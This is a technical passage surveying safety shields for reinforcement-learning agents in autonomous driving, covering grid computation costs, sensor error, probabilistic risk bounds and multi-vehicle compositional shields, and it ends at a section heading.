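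The model has to set a limit on such disturbances because, as Reed and Lahijanian point out, no shield can keep a system in a bounded safe region forever if the noise has no limit. If a disturbance large enough to cause a violation has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring each second, the chance of at least one in 12 days of driving is more than 60 per cent. A margin can make such events rarer, but an absolute guarantee requires assuming that they never happen.

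### When the sensor is wrong

If the distance sensor can be wrong by 1 metre, the true distance may be 29.5 metres when the sensor reads 30.5. The shield would then look up the 30–35 metre cell when the car is in the 25–30 metre cell, where a speed of 15 metres per second is too high.

Reissig and colleagues account for measurement error by enlarging the cells until they overlap. With an error of up to 1 metre, the cell for readings between 30 and 35 metres covers true distances from 29 to 36, and the shield allows only actions that are safe for all of them. In the obstacle example, the cell nearest the obstacle becomes unsafe, because a reading of half a metre may mean that the car has already hit it. The required distances therefore rise by a whole cell, or 5 metres, to 10, 20, 35 and 55 metres.

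Treating the sensor error as a disturbance in the car's motion instead does not always work, as Reissig and colleagues show with a small example. The sensor there confuses two states that require opposite actions. A controller can pass the check on the disturbed model and still misread the real state at every step, so it always picks the wrong action and never reaches its target.

The method of overlapping cells was also used to land a simulated airliner with errors in its sensors and controls. The controller provably landed the aircraft within the limits. The model had only three variables, but it needed more than 9 billion transitions.

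### What the position hides

The model may also leave out a variable that the car's safety depends on. Cano and colleagues note that being 1 metre from a wall is safe for a parked car but deadly at high speed. In their 2026 work on "higher-order safety", the shield stores past positions to compensate for the missing speed.

In a model that records only the position and lets the car move any number of cells at each step, the car can stop dead at any time. Every position short of the wall then counts as safe. The problem appears once the model limits acceleration. Cano and colleagues calculate speed and acceleration from the recorded positions *s*:

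- speed: (*s*ₜ − *s*ₜ₋₁) / Δ*τ*
- acceleration: (*s*ₜ − 2*s*ₜ₋₁ + *s*ₜ₋₂) / Δ*τ*²

In the braking game, suppose the car now has 2 free cells ahead of it. If it had 5 one step earlier, it is moving three cells per step and will crash if it can lower its speed by only one cell per step. If it also had 2 one step earlier, it is standing still and safe. The present position doesn't distinguish these cases, so the shield has to store the previous one as well.

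Memory of this kind takes a lot of computing time. Cano and colleagues show that the time to compute a shield for a rule of order *k* can grow with the number of positions to the power *k* + 1, where *k* is 1 for speed, 2 for acceleration and 3 for jerk. With 100 positions, there are 10,000 combinations for a speed limit, a million for an acceleration limit and 100 million for a jerk limit, each multiplied by the number of actions.

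The improved method handles the rules in increasing order and discards states that already violate a simpler rule. On a grid of about 540 by 120 positions, with limits up to the fourth order, it computed a shield in 24 seconds. With higher speeds and looser limits, it could discard almost no states early on and did not finish within a minute.

These proofs concern finite grids, and coarse grid positions are a poor measure of a real car's motion. With 5-metre cells and 1-second steps, a car that moves three cells in one step may have averaged between 10 and 20 metres per second. Acceleration calculated from these positions can be wrong by almost 10 metres per second squared, twice the full braking in the obstacle example. Measuring speed directly avoids most of this error, but the model then needs a separate variable for speed. Cano and colleagues leave open how their shields affect the underlying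 continuous motion.

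## Can a sound model of a vehicle be built at usable cost?

Engineers can compute a sound model of a simple vehicle with three variables in minutes. Each added variable multiplies the computation, and a model of a car steering among other cars needs nine or more. Researchers have reduced the computation by sampling the motion, choosing better coordinates, preparing parts of the shield in advance, or replacing the grid of states with formulas. All of these methods except sampling can keep the proof that the model is sound, but researchers have so far applied them mostly to bouncing balls, pendulums and small robots.

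### Why grids explode

A grid that divides each of *k* variables into *n* intervals has *n*ᵏ cells. For each pair of cell and action, a program must compute which cells the car may reach by the next step.

A car following another on a straight road needs three variables: the gap and the two speeds. A car that steers needs five of its own, namely two for its position and one each for heading, speed and steering angle. Another vehicle adds at least four more. With 100 cells per variable, three actions and 20 milliseconds per question, the cost grows as follows:

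| Variables | Cells | Questions | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 10 minutes |
| 3 | 1 million | 3 million | 17 hours |
| 4 | 100 million | 300 million | 69 days |
| 5 | 10 billion | 30 billion | 19 years |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 3 trillion | 1,900 years |

The questions are independent, so they can be answered in parallel, but six variables would still take almost two years on a thousand processors. A finer grid would take even longer, because halving the cell width in every direction multiplies the number of cells by 8 for three variables and by 64 for six.

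### Enclosing the motion or sampling it

The 20 milliseconds come from a 2023 study in which Brorholt and colleagues computed shields for the bouncing ball in two ways. The state is the ball's height and speed, and the player decides every tenth of a second whether to hit it.

The reachability program JuliaReach divides each tenth of a second into short intervals and computes a region guaranteed to contain every state the ball can reach. Sampling, by contrast, simulates only a few states from each cell. If the motion is partly random, as when the ball loses a random amount of energy in a bounce, the program can simulate the worst case.

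| Method | Cell width | Setting | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.02 | 4 states per cell | 1 min 50 s | Violation found in testing |
| Sampling | 0.02 | 16 states per cell | 2 min 14 s | No violation in a million runs |
| Sampling | 0.01 | 16 states per cell | 19 min | No violation in a million runs |
| Sampling | 0.01 | 256 states per cell | 57 min | No violation in a million runs |
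| JuliaReach | 0.01 | 50 slices per step | 24 h 30 min | Starting state counted as lost |
| JuliaReach | 0.01 | 100 slices per step | 41 h 5 min | Proved shield |

The finer grid has 3.6 million cells and two actions, so JuliaReach ran 7.2 million queries at about 20 milliseconds each. With 50 slices, the regions it computed were too large, and a full day of computing produced no shield. JuliaReach also produced no shield on the coarser grid, where 16 samples per cell were enough to build one that passed the test. The ball is an easy case for JuliaReach because its motion between bounces is linear, unlike the motion of a steering car.

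For the cruise-control problem, Brorholt and colleagues used only sampling. Computing a shield on a grid of 190,000 cells took 1 minute 50 seconds, but the method found no safe strategy from the starting state. On a grid of 1.5 million cells, they obtained shields in 13, 23 and 36 minutes, depending on the number of samples. JuliaReach would need about 25 hours for the larger grid if each reachability computation took no longer than in the bouncing-ball problem.

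Sampling also requires exponentially more simulations as the number of variables grows. With four points per variable, each combination of cell and action needs 16 simulations for two variables and 4,096 for six. For the oil pump model, which had the most variables in the study, going from two points per variable to four raised the time from 32 minutes to more than five hours.

### What a million clean runs establish

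If a shield failed in a fraction *p* of all runs, the chance of a million clean runs would be (1 − *p*)^1,000,000. This chance falls below 1 per cent once *p* exceeds 4.6 in a million, so the test rules out higher failure rates with 99 per cent confidence. Each run with the ball lasts two minutes, so the limit is one failure in about 7,200 hours. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, could stay within that limit and still have more than one failure a day.

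The figure also holds only for situations the simulator produces. If the car in front picks one of three actions at random at each step, a particular sequence of 20 actions occurs about once in 3.5 billion attempts, so a million runs would probably miss it. A proved shield covers that sequence too. The random agents in these tests challenge a shield more than a well-behaved trained agent would, but they rarely move towards danger for many steps in a row.

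One of their results shows how much such a test can miss. On a coarse grid for a voltage converter, a shield built by sampling two points per variable passed its test. Sampling three points, including the original two, revealed more transitions, which made the starting state a losing one. Those transitions are real, so no sound shield exists on that grid.

The converter's shield was not necessarily dangerous, because a missing transition matters only if the shield relies on its absence, and the grid already allows for more than can actually happen. Brorholt and colleagues drew 100 million random states of the ball and found that three points per variable captured more than 99 per cent of the actual transitions on all but the coarsest grids. They think this accuracy, together with the grid's extra transitions, explains the clean runs. The explanation is plausible, but it gives no bound for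 other systems.

### Coordinates that follow the motion

The grid needs far fewer cells if their borders follow the paths the system takes. Brorholt and colleagues (2024) therefore lay the grid over transformed coordinates. To find a cell's successors, their program converts the cell to the original coordinates, applies the original motion for one step and converts the result back to the transformed coordinates. They prove that a shield computed this way is safe for the original system, provided the program finds all the successors.

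For the ball, height was replaced with energy, which stays constant while the ball is in the air. Energy per kilogram is 9.81*p* + *v*²/2, where *p* is the height and *v* the velocity. This change shrank the grid from 520,000 cells to 650 and cut the computing time from 19 minutes to 1.3 seconds, although the comparison is rough because the 2023 study gives a higher cell count for the 19-minute run. The second coordinate has to be velocity. Energy and height together don't distinguish a rising ball from a falling one, and a grid that used them marked every cell unsafe.

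For a satellite that had to avoid several obstacles, the grid shrank from 176,400 cells to 27,300, and the computation time fell from 2 minutes 41 seconds to 10 seconds. The third system was a pole balanced on a cart, for which the researchers knew of no helpful constant. They ran three rounds of the game on a coarse grid, fitted a curve to the resulting rough boundary, and measured the pole's angular speed relative to that curve. This reduced the number of cells by only about half.

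All these times are for sampled transitions, so the 1.3 seconds is not comparable to JuliaReach's 41 hours. Changing coordinates is compatible with proving the model sound, but the study did not measure how long the two take together.

For a car following another, the spare distance from the obstacle example becomes the gap that would remain if both braked to a stop. If both can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it is

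*d* + *w*²/10 − *v*²/10

where *d* is the gap, *w* the speed of the car in front and *v* the speed of the car behind. While the car behind brakes fully, the value cannot fall, whatever the car in front does within its braking limit. The grid still needs the two speeds as further variables, so better coordinates allow coarser cells but leave the exponent at three.

Dropping a variable saves more cells. The pole's shield omits the cart's position and speed because neither affects how the pole falls. With 30 cells per variable, this reduces the total from 810,000 cells to 900.

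### Storing the shield

The finished table must also fit in the memory of the vehicle's computer. At one byte per cell, a trillion cells take up a terabyte. Uppaal Coshy, the tool Brorholt and colleagues presented in 2025, merges neighbouring cells with the same allowed actions into larger rectangles. It stores these as a decision tree, a series of comparisons such as "is the speed below 3?". The smaller shield allows exactly the same actions as the original.

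For the ball, the tool computed a shield with 1.43 million cells in 218 seconds and merged them into 2,972 rectangles in another 53 seconds. With energy as a coordinate, it needed 1,300 cells and 5 seconds, and the cells merged into 79 rectangles. Merging happens after the computation, so it reduces the memory needed in the car but not the work of building the model.

Uppaal Coshy treats randomness less strictly than the 2023 study. Its simulator draws random outcomes, and the user chooses how many times to repeat each simulation. With 20 repeats, the computation for the voltage converter took 1,430 seconds, although its grid had a tenth as many cells as the ball's. Each shield had no violations in 10,000 test runs, which rules out failure rates above about 5 in 10,000. The earlier tests set a limit roughly a hundred times lower.

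### Obstacles that appear on the way

The shields described so far need a complete map in advance. If a robot senses an area of 20 by 20 cells, obstacles can be arranged in 2⁴⁰⁰ ways, too many to compute a shield for each in advance. Computing a new shield from scratch at every step is slow.

In their 2025 paper on dynamic shields, Corsi and colleagues compute one shield for each cell before the robot sets off, as if that cell held the only obstacle. When the robot sees which cells are occupied, a program combines the shields for those cells and keeps only the actions that all of them allow.

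Combining the shields for separate obstacles can leave dead ends. Suppose the robot is heading for a gap too narrow to fit through. The shield for the left-hand obstacle lets it continue because it can still swerve right, and the shield for the right-hand obstacle does so because it can still swerve left. At the gap, no action satisfies both shields. The program therefore runs the backward algorithm again on the remaining transitions, which are far fewer than in the full model. Corsi and colleagues prove that this gives the same shield as computing it from scratch on the same grid.

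The method counts everything beyond the robot's view as an obstacle, so the robot must always be able to stay within the area it has seen. If the new view yields no usable shield, the robot keeps the old one. Keeping the old shield is safe because the theorem assumes that obstacles never move, which holds for parked cars but not for moving ones.

The robot has three variables, two for position and one for heading, and the model includes small disturbances. Preparation took 3 to 19 minutes, depending on cell size. Computing the transitions took 2 to 10 minutes of this, well under a millisecond per question. Making the model sound took much less computation than for the ball because a short formula gives the robot's next position and there is no bounce mid-step.

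Updating the shield took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step, up to five times faster than recomputing it from scratch. But the robot's model has steps of a tenth of a second, so the updates are too slow to run in real time. A car travelling at 20 metres per second would cover 20 metres during a one-second update. Unlike a car, the robot can also set its speed directly and stop instantly. When the shield overrules the agent, it picks the allowed action closest to the one the agent proposed, but the robot still sometimes got stuck.

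### Rules about numbers instead of cells

A shield can avoid the grid if its rules refer to numbers directly. LTL modulo theories allows this by adding comparisons such as "the speed is below 13.9" to linear temporal logic. The "theory" is the set of laws for the kind of number involved.

An ordinary shield treats each numerical comparison as a true-or-false value independent of the others. *Shield Synthesis for Real* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) shows how this goes wrong in an engine controller. One rule keeps an error below 0.2 and another keeps it below 0.02. The shield could require the error to be below 0.02 but not below 0.2, which is impossible. The paper's method finds such impossible combinations before solving the game used to construct the shield.

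While the system runs, Wu and colleagues' program converts the shield's yes-or-no outputs back into numbers. It first extrapolates from recent values and checks whether the result satisfies the rules. If it doesn't, a linear-programming solver computes a value instead. This procedure favours smooth corrections over sudden jumps. Wu and colleagues tried it on several applications, including adaptive cruise control and autonomous driving.

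Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, extended the approach to integers and nonlinear arithmetic. In their running example, *x* is an input and *y* the agent's output, both whole numbers. If *x* is below 10, the next *y* must be above 9. If *x* is 10 or more, *y* must not exceed *x*. Suppose *x* was 5 and is now 10, and the agent proposes 11. The shield works in three stages:

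1. It translates the input into true or false comparisons.
2. A finite controller determines which comparisons the output must satisfy, here *y* > 9 and *y* ≤ 10.
3. A solver finds a number that fits. The only one is 10, so 10 replaces 11.

If several values satisfy the specification, the solver can choose the one closest to what the agent proposed. On 13 specifications from Wu and colleagues, finding a replacement took 0.157 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.557 milliseconds for the older method. Finding the closest value took about 0.17 milliseconds on average, so a car could easily do it at every step.

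One kind of finite controller uses only a single combination of comparisons and sometimes overrules a safe action because the action belongs to another combination. The other kind uses the whole winning region and interferes less, but takes longer to compute.

The guarantee covers only the formula, so engineers have to write the physics of braking and steering into it themselves.

### Continuous actions with a check in advance

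In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kim, Corsi and colleagues wrote such physics into the rules for a small simulated robot. The agent receives 30 numbers, 23 of them distances from a lidar (a laser sensor), and chooses how far to turn and how far to move. One rule forbids a right turn if any distance is below a threshold that depends on how the robot moves and how far it can turn in one step. Another limits each forward move to the free space ahead.

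Before the robot runs, a program checks that, for every possible input and every state of the shield's memory, at least one action satisfies all the rules. Kim and colleagues added a rule against repeating a recent action in the same place, to stop the robot from going in circles. One version of this rule always left the robot an allowed action in 500 test episodes, but the check proved that it could leave the robot with none.

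The choice of replacement made a large difference to a deliberately bad agent, which Kim and colleagues created by cutting off a trained agent's lidar data:

| Shield | Reached target | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 78% |
| Collision rules | 40% | 0% |
| Collision and loop rules | 47% | 1% |
| Both, with the closest safe turn | 69% | 1% |

The remaining collisions came from obstacles between the laser beams. The beams are about 15 degrees apart, so the gaps between them are 26 centimetres wide at 1 metre and 2.6 metres wide at 10 metres. In a second test, four agents with full information about one another had to cross a shared space. Unshielded agents, which had not learned to avoid collisions, collided in 35 to 49 per cent of runs, and shielded ones never did.

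These rules look only one step ahead, which is enough for a robot that can stop at once. A car needs its stopping distance in the formula. With the obstacle from the earlier example, steps of one second and braking at 5 metres per second squared, an acceleration *a* is safe if

*d* − *v* − *a*/2 ≥ (*v* + *a*)²/10

The left side is the distance remaining after the step, and the right side is the distance needed to stop from the new speed. At 10 metres per second with 30 metres free, the largest safe acceleration is about 3.5 metres per second squared. If the agent proposes 5, the shield substitutes 3.5. The shield would allow 5 with 35 metres free, whereas the sound grid required 45 metres.

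The check by Kim and colleagues would reject this rule as it stands, since a car travelling at 20 metres per second one metre from a wall has no safe action. Engineers would have to add the assumption that the car starts with enough room, and prove that the shield preserves it. A line of algebra shows that full braking does so here. For a car steering among others, it is hard to find a formula that the shield preserves, and engineers would have to do this in place of the work that the grid algorithm does automatically.

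Speed is another obstacle. Kim and colleagues say their method does not yet work in real time. If the search for the closest safe action takes too long, their program uses any safe action the solver finds instead.

### Running the shield only where the network can fail

*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a formula-based shield slows an agent down. In Particle World, where an agent moves across a plane and avoids obstacles, the shield changed only 5 to 11 per cent of the actions, but it had to check all of them, and episodes took 31 to 40 times as long as without it.

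Their remedy is to prove in advance where the network needs no supervision. One program splits the input space into regions and uses samples to label each as probably safe or unsafe. Marabou, a verifier for neural networks, then tries to prove that the network obeys the rules everywhere in each "safe" region. If it finds a counterexample, the region is relabeled unsafe. A third program merges the unsafe regions, about 60,000 on average, so that the agent can quickly check whether its current input falls in one. The shield runs only in these regions and chooses replacement actions as before.

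Verification took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per network on a computing cluster. The shield was then active for 29 to 45 per cent of steps, and episodes took 13 to 22 times as long as without a shield. For a lidar robot, the slowdown fell from a factor of 4–5 to a factor of 1.5–3.6. However, Corsi and colleagues skipped the verifier for that robot to save time, so its unsupervised regions are only probably safe.

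The proofs apply to only one network, so the verifier has to be run again after any further training, whereas an ordinary shield works with any agent. The method is therefore better suited to a finished driving agent than to one that is still learning. The verifier was also useful as a test. The five best agents in Particle World had no collisions in 100 trials each, but Marabou found inputs that would make every one of them break the rules.

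### Guarantees and costs compared

| Method | Guarantee | Largest vehicle or other system tested | Preparation | Work at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable sets | Proof for all modelled motion | Ball, 2 variables | 41 hours | Table lookup |
| Sampling | Statistical | Two cars in line, 3 variables | 13–36 minutes | Table lookup |
| New coordinates | Proof if no successor is missing; the tests used samples | Satellite, 2 variables | 10 seconds | Conversion and lookup |
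| Uppaal Coshy | Statistical | Ball, 2 variables and a mode | 4–5 minutes | Decision tree |
| Dynamic shields | Proof for stationary obstacles | Steering robot, 3 variables | 3–19 minutes | Up to a few seconds |
| LTL modulo theories | Proof that outputs obey the formula | Formulas without a separate motion model | Not given | About 0.2 milliseconds |
| Continuous-space shields | Proof that a permitted action always exists | Lidar robot, 30 inputs | Not given | Too slow for real time |
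| Verification-guided shields | Proof where the verifier has checked the network | Particle World agent | About 1.5–2.5 hours | 13–22 times the unshielded time |

The steering robot is the best basis for estimating the preparation time of a sound grid for a car. Adding speed and steering angle, with 20 values each, would multiply the number of cells by 400. If the preparation time grew in proportion, it would rise to between 21 hours and 5 days, which is tolerable for a computation that engineers run once. Adding a second vehicle, with four variables of 20 values each, would multiply the time by another 160,000, and the computation would take centuries.

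## What must the shield assume about other road users?

A shield must assume limits on what other road users can do, because if they could do anything, another driver could always force a crash and no shield could prevent it. Assuming that they behave well makes a shield possible, but its guarantee ends as soon as one of them behaves worse than assumed. Engineers can help by assigning a probability to bad behaviour, putting shields in the other vehicles too, or correcting the model during the drive, but the guarantee still depends on some assumption about other people.

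### A lorry that may cut in

Suppose a car is overtaking a line of lorries that travel at 15 metres per second. Any of the lorries may pull out in front of the car and then brake as hard as it can. All the vehicles can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the car starts braking the moment a lorry pulls out. As in ordinary following, it needs a gap of at least

*v*²/10 − *w*²/10

where *v* is the car's speed and *w* the lorry's. At 20 metres per second, that is 17.5 metres.

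If the shield assumes that a lorry may pull out even when there is no gap, the car cannot guarantee that it will avoid a collision whenever it is faster than the lorry beside it, so it can never overtake. If the shield also assumes that drivers may swerve into the car's side, the car has no safe state within reach of another vehicle, even when it is standing still.

Engineers therefore assume a smallest gap *g* at which others cut in. The car's highest safe speed is then √(*w*² + 10*g*):

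| Smallest gap assumed | Highest speed beside lorries at 15 m/s | Highest speed beside a standing queue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 15 m/s | 0 m/s |
| 10 m | 18.0 m/s | 10 m/s |
| 20 m | 20.6 m/s | 14.1 m/s |
| 40 m | 25 m/s | 20 m/s |

The model encodes the assumption as a safety property of the traffic, such as G(cut-in → gap ≥ 20). If a vehicle pulls out less than 20 metres ahead, the model automaton enters its error state. This state counts as a win for the agent, so the shield doesn't have to protect the car from such a move. Engineers should measure the gap when the other vehicle starts to change lanes. If they measured it at the end of the lane change, the shield would allow the car to make the assumption false by accelerating into the gap.

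Now suppose the engineers chose 20 metres, the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, and a lorry pulls out 10 metres ahead at 15 metres per second. If both brake fully, the car hits the lorry after 2 seconds, with a speed difference of 5 metres per second. If the lorry keeps its speed, the gap shrinks by only 2.5 metres while the car slows to match it. Braking at once would often prevent a crash, but the basic shield stops restricting the agent when the lorry pulls out, so it needs a fallback.

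### Caution in dense traffic

If engineers assume that a driver might pull out just 10 metres ahead, a worst-case shield limits the car to 36 kilometres per hour when passing a standing queue, even if only one driver in a million would pull out that close. To allow twice that speed, they would have to assume that no driver will pull out less than 40 metres ahead. That assumption is false in dense traffic, where drivers routinely merge into much shorter gaps.

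*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a worst-case shield for a simulated motorway. The car can change lanes, accelerate, brake or do nothing, and the shield enforces a distance of 20 metres, with no tolerated risk and no time limit. With the braking figures above, that distance is enough for a car at 20 metres per second only if the vehicle in front is going at least 14 metres per second. The shield's size depends heavily on how freely the modelled car can move. With two lanes and a fixed speed, the shield's policy has a size of 358. Letting the speed vary increases this to 3,553, and adding a third lane increases it to 232,216.

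Engineers can treat some parts of the environment as random and others as hostile. The examples in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* include an agent that slips on a tile with a probability of 10 per cent, and another that must escape an opponent who may make any move. A traffic model could likewise assign a probability to a skid and still treat the other drivers as opponents. But the shield would then be just as cautious about cut-ins as before, so probabilistic shields assign probabilities to the drivers' actions as well.

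### Calculating the risk of each action

A probabilistic shield needs a behaviour model for every other road user. For example, a model might give a lorry a 1 in 1,000 chance of pulling out at each step. Together with the car's own motion, these models form a Markov decision process (MDP). For each action, a model checker calculates the probability of staying safe for the next *h* steps if the agent takes that action now and the safest actions afterwards. The shield blocks actions for which this probability is too low.

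"Too risky" can mean more than a fixed limit, or much worse than the best action available. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, use the relative rule: an action is unsafe if its probability of staying safe is below λ times that of the safest action. Here are both rules with made-up figures, a fixed limit of 1 per cent and λ = 0.99:

| Situation | Action | Probability of staying safe | Fixed limit | Relative limit |
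|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | Brake | 99.9% | Allowed | Allowed |
| Open road | Keep speed | 99.5% | Allowed | Allowed |
| Open road | Accelerate | 96.0% | Blocked | Blocked |
| After a close cut-in | Brake | 90.0% | Blocked | Allowed |
| After a close cut-in | Keep speed | 89.5% | Blocked | Allowed |
| After a close cut-in | Accelerate | 60.0% | Blocked | Blocked |

The fixed limit can rule out every action, so it needs a fallback. The relative limit always allows the safest action, but it doesn't cap the total risk. After the cut-in, it lets the car keep its speed even though the risk is 10.5 per cent.

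The horizon *h* is finite because a longer horizon takes more computation, and because over unlimited time even a tiny persistent risk adds up to certainty, which would make every action look equally bad. But a shield with too short a horizon can miss danger. Suppose a car at 20 metres per second is 60 metres from a stationary obstacle and accelerates for one second at 5 metres per second squared. It can no longer stop in time, but the crash comes 2.8 seconds after the decision, so a shield that looks 2 seconds ahead calculates no risk. Goodall and Belardinelli explicitly assume in their proofs that every unsafe action can be detected within some fixed number of steps. They use a car's stopping distance to illustrate why this is reasonable.

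Calculating the risk of every action in every state in advance takes too long for large models. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) calculate the risks while the agent is moving. Their agent makes decisions only at certain places, such as the end of a corridor. Before the agent reaches the next one, the shield analyses the actions available there for every position the other agents might have reached by then. They tested this on a two-player version of the game Snake. A car that decides every half-second leaves much less time for the calculation.

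Könighofer and colleagues also assume that each of the other agents chooses its next task with probabilities that depend only on its own location. Their behaviour models therefore cannot represent a driver who slows down to let the car in or speeds up to keep it out. Könighofer and colleagues leave cooperative and hostile behaviour outside the scope of their paper.

*Towards Responsible AI* applies MDP-based shields to a car in a parking lot, with a separate shield for each pedestrian. This keeps the models small, but the risks allowed by each shield add up across pedestrians. If each of ten shields allowed a 1 per cent risk, the total risk could approach 10 per cent.

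### How small risks add up over a trip

Risks also add up over time. A half-hour drive has 3,600 steps of half a second. If the agent takes a risk *p* at every step, the probability of at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *p*)³⁶⁰⁰:

| Risk taken at each step | Risk over half an hour |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.5% |
| 1 in a million | 0.36% |

An agent will not use the full tolerance at every step, but the shield allows it to. To guarantee a risk of at most 1 per cent for the whole trip, a shield with a constant limit must set it at about 2.8 in a million per step.

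Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the overall risk stays within a bound ε if the limits for each step add up to no more than ε and the car starts in a state where a backup policy meets the bound. For drives of unlimited length, they suggest a limit of 6ε/(π²*n*²) for step *n*. With ε at 1 per cent, the first step may carry a risk of 0.6 per cent and the 3,600th only about 5 in 10 billion, so the agent has to drive more and more cautiously even though the road is no more dangerous. In practice, they prefer to track how much of the total risk allowance remains, subtracting only the risk of an immediate violation at each step.

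*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that the usual shields with relative limits do not guarantee any overall bound on risk. In one example with a bound of 10 per cent, the agent faces two avoidable risks and then an unavoidable one, each of 10 per cent. The shield lets the agent take all three, for a total risk of 27.1 per cent.

They also prove that no shield of the usual kind can both keep every agent within the bound and avoid interfering with safe ones. In a driving version of their argument, a car is sent to junction A or junction B with equal probability. At either junction, waiting is safe and going always causes a crash. The permitted risk is 50 per cent, so an agent that would go at only one of the junctions is within the limit, but an agent that would go at both always crashes. When the car is at A and the agent proposes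 to go, the shield cannot tell whether the agent would also have gone at B. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with the safe agent that would go only at A. If it allows the action at A and, by the same reasoning, at B, the agent that would go at both crashes every time.

Heck and colleagues therefore construct several shields with weaker properties. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on the branches it did not take. It never interferes with a safe agent, but it can let the risk exceed the bound. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those branches, so it always keeps the risk within the bound, but in the experiments it was no more permissive than a shield with zero risk tolerance. A saturated shield fixes one division of the risk, for example "go at A, wait at B", and allows as much as that division permits while keeping the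 risk within the bound. A program can approximate such a shield by going through a log of the agent's past choices and allowing each one only if the worst-case risk stays within the bound.

In a test with a simulated delivery drone and a risk limit of 20 per cent, a zero-tolerance shield allowed 21 per cent of a greedy agent's choices. A shield built from logs allowed 66 per cent, at a risk of exactly 20 per cent. A shield that limited only the added risk at each step allowed every choice, at a risk of 24 per cent. The method requires the exact probabilities, and none of the tests involved traffic.

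### When nobody knows the exact probabilities

The estimated probability that a driver will cut in may be wrong. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each probability in the MDP with a range. The shield has to keep the bound for the worst values within the ranges, as if an opponent chose them.

Their shield gives the agent a violation budget, which is the probability of a violation it is still allowed. At each step, the agent chooses an action and divides its budget among the possible next situations. The average of these new budgets, weighted by the worst-case probabilities, must not exceed the current budget. At the two junctions, the agent could start with a budget of 0.5 and assign 1 to A and 0 to B. This avoids the problem that Heck and colleagues found, because the agent has to decide in advance how much risk it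 will take on each branch. If the probability of reaching A could be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, the agent can assign A at most 0.83, because 0.6 × 0.83 is about 0.5. It may then go at A with a probability of at most 83 per cent.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every agent that keeps to its budget is safe and that, under certain conditions, the shield lets the agent earn as much reward as the best safe policy, or nearly as much. However, the agent has a harder problem to learn. In Goodall and Belardinelli's tests, their own method earned more reward on all four problems than an earlier shield that also divides a budget among the next states.

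The ranges can come from data. If an event has not occurred in *N* observations, the method's upper limit for its probability is 1 − 0.025^(1/*N*) at 95 per cent confidence. A thousand observations without a close cut-in give a limit of 0.37 per cent. If every close cut-in led to a crash, it would take about 1.3 million such observations, all from the same state and action of the model, to bring the limit below the 2.8 in a million needed for the half-hour drive.

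With too few samples, the ranges are so wide that no shield exists, as happened in one of the Pacman tests. Shields based on estimates without ranges were available sooner, but they often missed the required safety level when samples were scarce.

Data also cannot prove that something never happens. If engineers don't know which transitions are possible, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues require them to assume a known minimum probability for every possible transition. For traffic, this means assuming that no kind of driving is both possible and extremely rare.

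### Several vehicles with shields

If other vehicles have shields too, engineers can replace some assumptions about traffic with guarantees. But shields designed separately may not work together. Suppose two cars meet where the road narrows to one lane, and each can go or wait. Only "both go" is unsafe, so a joint shield that controls both cars can allow the other three combinations. If each car has its own shield, which lets it go only when that is safe whatever the other car does, neither car will ever go. If each shield instead lets its car go because the other could still wait, both cars could go at once and crash.

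The model needed for a joint shield grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) shows how to split the shield for a column of cars into smaller shields for individual cars. The driver of the front car may do anything within the model's limits, and every car behind it must stay more than 0 and less than 200 metres from the one ahead. Once a second, each of these cars chooses an acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 metres per second squared. It observes only the distance to the car ahead and the two cars' speeds, so its shield needs just three variables, while a column of ten cars has 19 in total.

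Giving each car its own shield, with no assumption about the car behind, fails for every car except the last. In the model, cars that collide are damaged and come to a standstill, so a car hit from behind can no longer control its distance from the car ahead. Its own shield can't prevent this. Brorholt and colleagues solve the problem by letting each car assume that the one behind will never hit it. The shield of the car behind guarantees this, so the cars can be proved safe one at a time, from the back of the column to the front. In their two case studies, splitting the shield cut the computing time from hours to seconds, and the cars didn't need to communicate.

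The proof holds only if every following car has a shield. If a human driver joins the column, the car in front of that driver again relies on an unproved assumption.

The reasoning also needs an order in which each car relies only on guarantees that have already been established. Where the road narrows, each car relies on the other, so no such order exists. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) handles such cases with contracts that give each agent its own rule in temporal logic. If the second car's rule is that it always waits, the first car may go. A program accepts a set of rules only if the resulting shields together keep all of them. During training, another program tries out the accepted contracts and favours those that bring more reward. This preserves useful combinations of actions without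 communication, but the cars must all have adopted the same contract in advance.

In Xiao, Lyu and Dolan's *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), shields merge when agents come close and split when the agents move apart. Agents with separate shields tend to get stuck at the border between them, because neither shield has information about the other side. Merging removes the border, but if all the agents gather in one place, as they would in a traffic jam, the method ends up with a single joint shield. To keep the computation manageable, the shields look only a fixed number of steps ahead, and Brorholt and colleagues object that this does not guarantee safety indefinitely. Xiao and colleagues tested their method on grid maps and simple moving particles, not on traffic.

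### Repairing an assumption that has failed

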